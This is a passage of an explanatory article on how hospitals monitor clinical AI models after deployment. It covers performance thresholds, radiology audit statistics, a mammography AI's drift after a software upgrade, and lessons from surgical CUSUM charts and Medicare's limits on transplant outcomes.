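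OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, reports in a summary of Stanford's work that an acceptance band of 75 to 125 per cent guides decisions to retrain or retire models. If this second-hand figure is accurate, it is a rare example of a numerical limit in use. If the band is relative to expected performance, a model's sensitivity could fall from 80 to 60 per cent and stay within the band, even though the model would miss 20 more of every 100 cases.

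The Royal College of Radiologists leaves each department to set its own thresholds for escalation, in proportion to clinical risk and workload. A rise in disagreement between AI and radiologists could lead to closer monitoring, a larger sample or temporary suspension. In the College's example, disagreement over collapsed lungs rises from 3 to 8 per cent over two audits, and the department reviews the affected cases.

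The size of the audit determines how much that rise means. In a sample of 50 X-rays, 8 per cent is 4 disagreements, and a tool with a steady rate of 3 per cent would produce at least that many about 6 per cent of the time. The rate also doesn't show who was wrong. Disagreement can rise because the AI has started to find collapsed lungs that radiologists miss, so the department has to establish the right answer for each case.

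The Royal College of Radiologists also reports what happened after the mammography upgrade tripled an AI's recall rate, leaving it flagging nearly half of all studies. Analysts traced the rise to changes in contrast and image processing and set a new cut-off for the updated software. The recall rate returned to what clinicians expected and sensitivity stayed high, without anyone having to retrain or withdraw the AI.

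None of these accounts describes a limit on CVaR. Some list calibration as worth checking but give no number that would trigger a review.

It is hard to tell how common even this much monitoring is. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 65 per cent of US hospitals used predictive models, and 61 per cent of those had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data. A single evaluation would count, so the survey doesn't show how many hospitals continue monitoring or have a limit. IHI reports that most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring.

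Research on live monitoring is also thin. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after development and included 18, only some of which monitored systems in live use. They found monitoring easier to act on when hospitals had linked it to corrective steps, but they caution that their findings are not tested standards. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, reviewed 22 studies on the governance of AI in hospitals, with an emphasis on the United States, and identified surveillance after approval as one of four critical gaps.

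A shared US method may come from ECRI, which has a contract with the FDA to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Schabacker announced the contract on 18 November 2026 and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. According to Health Data Management, he gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI's network for reporting medical device problems now also covers AI, and reports have begun to arrive. Such reports can reveal a fault that no one thought to measure, but they can't show how often problems occur, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

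### Lessons from surgery and transplants

Hospitals have more experience with limits on surgical results. In 2001, a public inquiry into children's heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary in England estimated that 30 to 35 more babies under one had died there between 1991 and 1995 than would be expected at a typical English unit. The hospital had had enough data to raise questions since the late 1980s, but responsibility for acting on the data was unclear, a problem that a limit alone would not have solved.

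After the inquiry, statisticians applied risk-adjusted charts to Bristol's records. These resemble the CUSUM chart but account for how ill each patient was. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds 0.67 points if the patient's predicted risk was 2 per cent and 0.36 if it was 40 per cent. A survival subtracts 0.02 points at the lower risk and 0.34 at the higher. Surgeons who take on difficult cases therefore get more credit for each patient who lives.

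The adjustment works only while the predicted risks are accurate. Once EuroSCORE was predicting 2.7 deaths for each one that occurred, a heart surgery unit with twice the national death rate would have looked better than expected. A hospital that uses a risk model to judge an AI system also has to check the risk model for drift.

US transplant programmes faced a published numerical limit from 2007. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, flagged a programme only if deaths or failed transplants within a year exceeded the expected number by more than 3, were more than 1.5 times that number, and were significantly higher than expected at the one-sided 5 per cent level. With a simple Poisson test, a programme that expected 2 deaths would be flagged at 6, and one that expected 40 would be flagged at 61. Combining the conditions prevented Medicare from flagging small programmes for one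 or two unlucky deaths, but it also let them reach three times the expected number before they were flagged.

A flagged programme risked losing Medicare funding, but it could present mitigating circumstances or agree to a supervised improvement plan. In 2016 Medicare raised the ratio for its most serious finding from 1.5 to 1.85, partly because results had improved nationally. A limit set relative to the average becomes stricter as the average improves. If the national failure rate falls from 10 to 8 per cent, the rate permitted under a ratio of 1.5 falls from 15 to 12 per cent. Raising the ratio to 1.85 keeps the permitted rate at about 15 per cent.

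The flags may also have changed which patients received transplants. Schold and colleagues reported in 2013 that kidney programmes with low ratings went on to perform fewer transplants, while other programmes performed more. The low-rated programmes may have turned away riskier patients, or patients and their doctors may have avoided those programmes. In 2019 Medicare stopped using the outcome test to re-approve existing programmes because it was worried that programmes were avoiding some patients and organs. A hospital can watch for the same reaction to an AI limit by recording how many patients it excludes from the system after a crossing, how ill they are and what happens to them.
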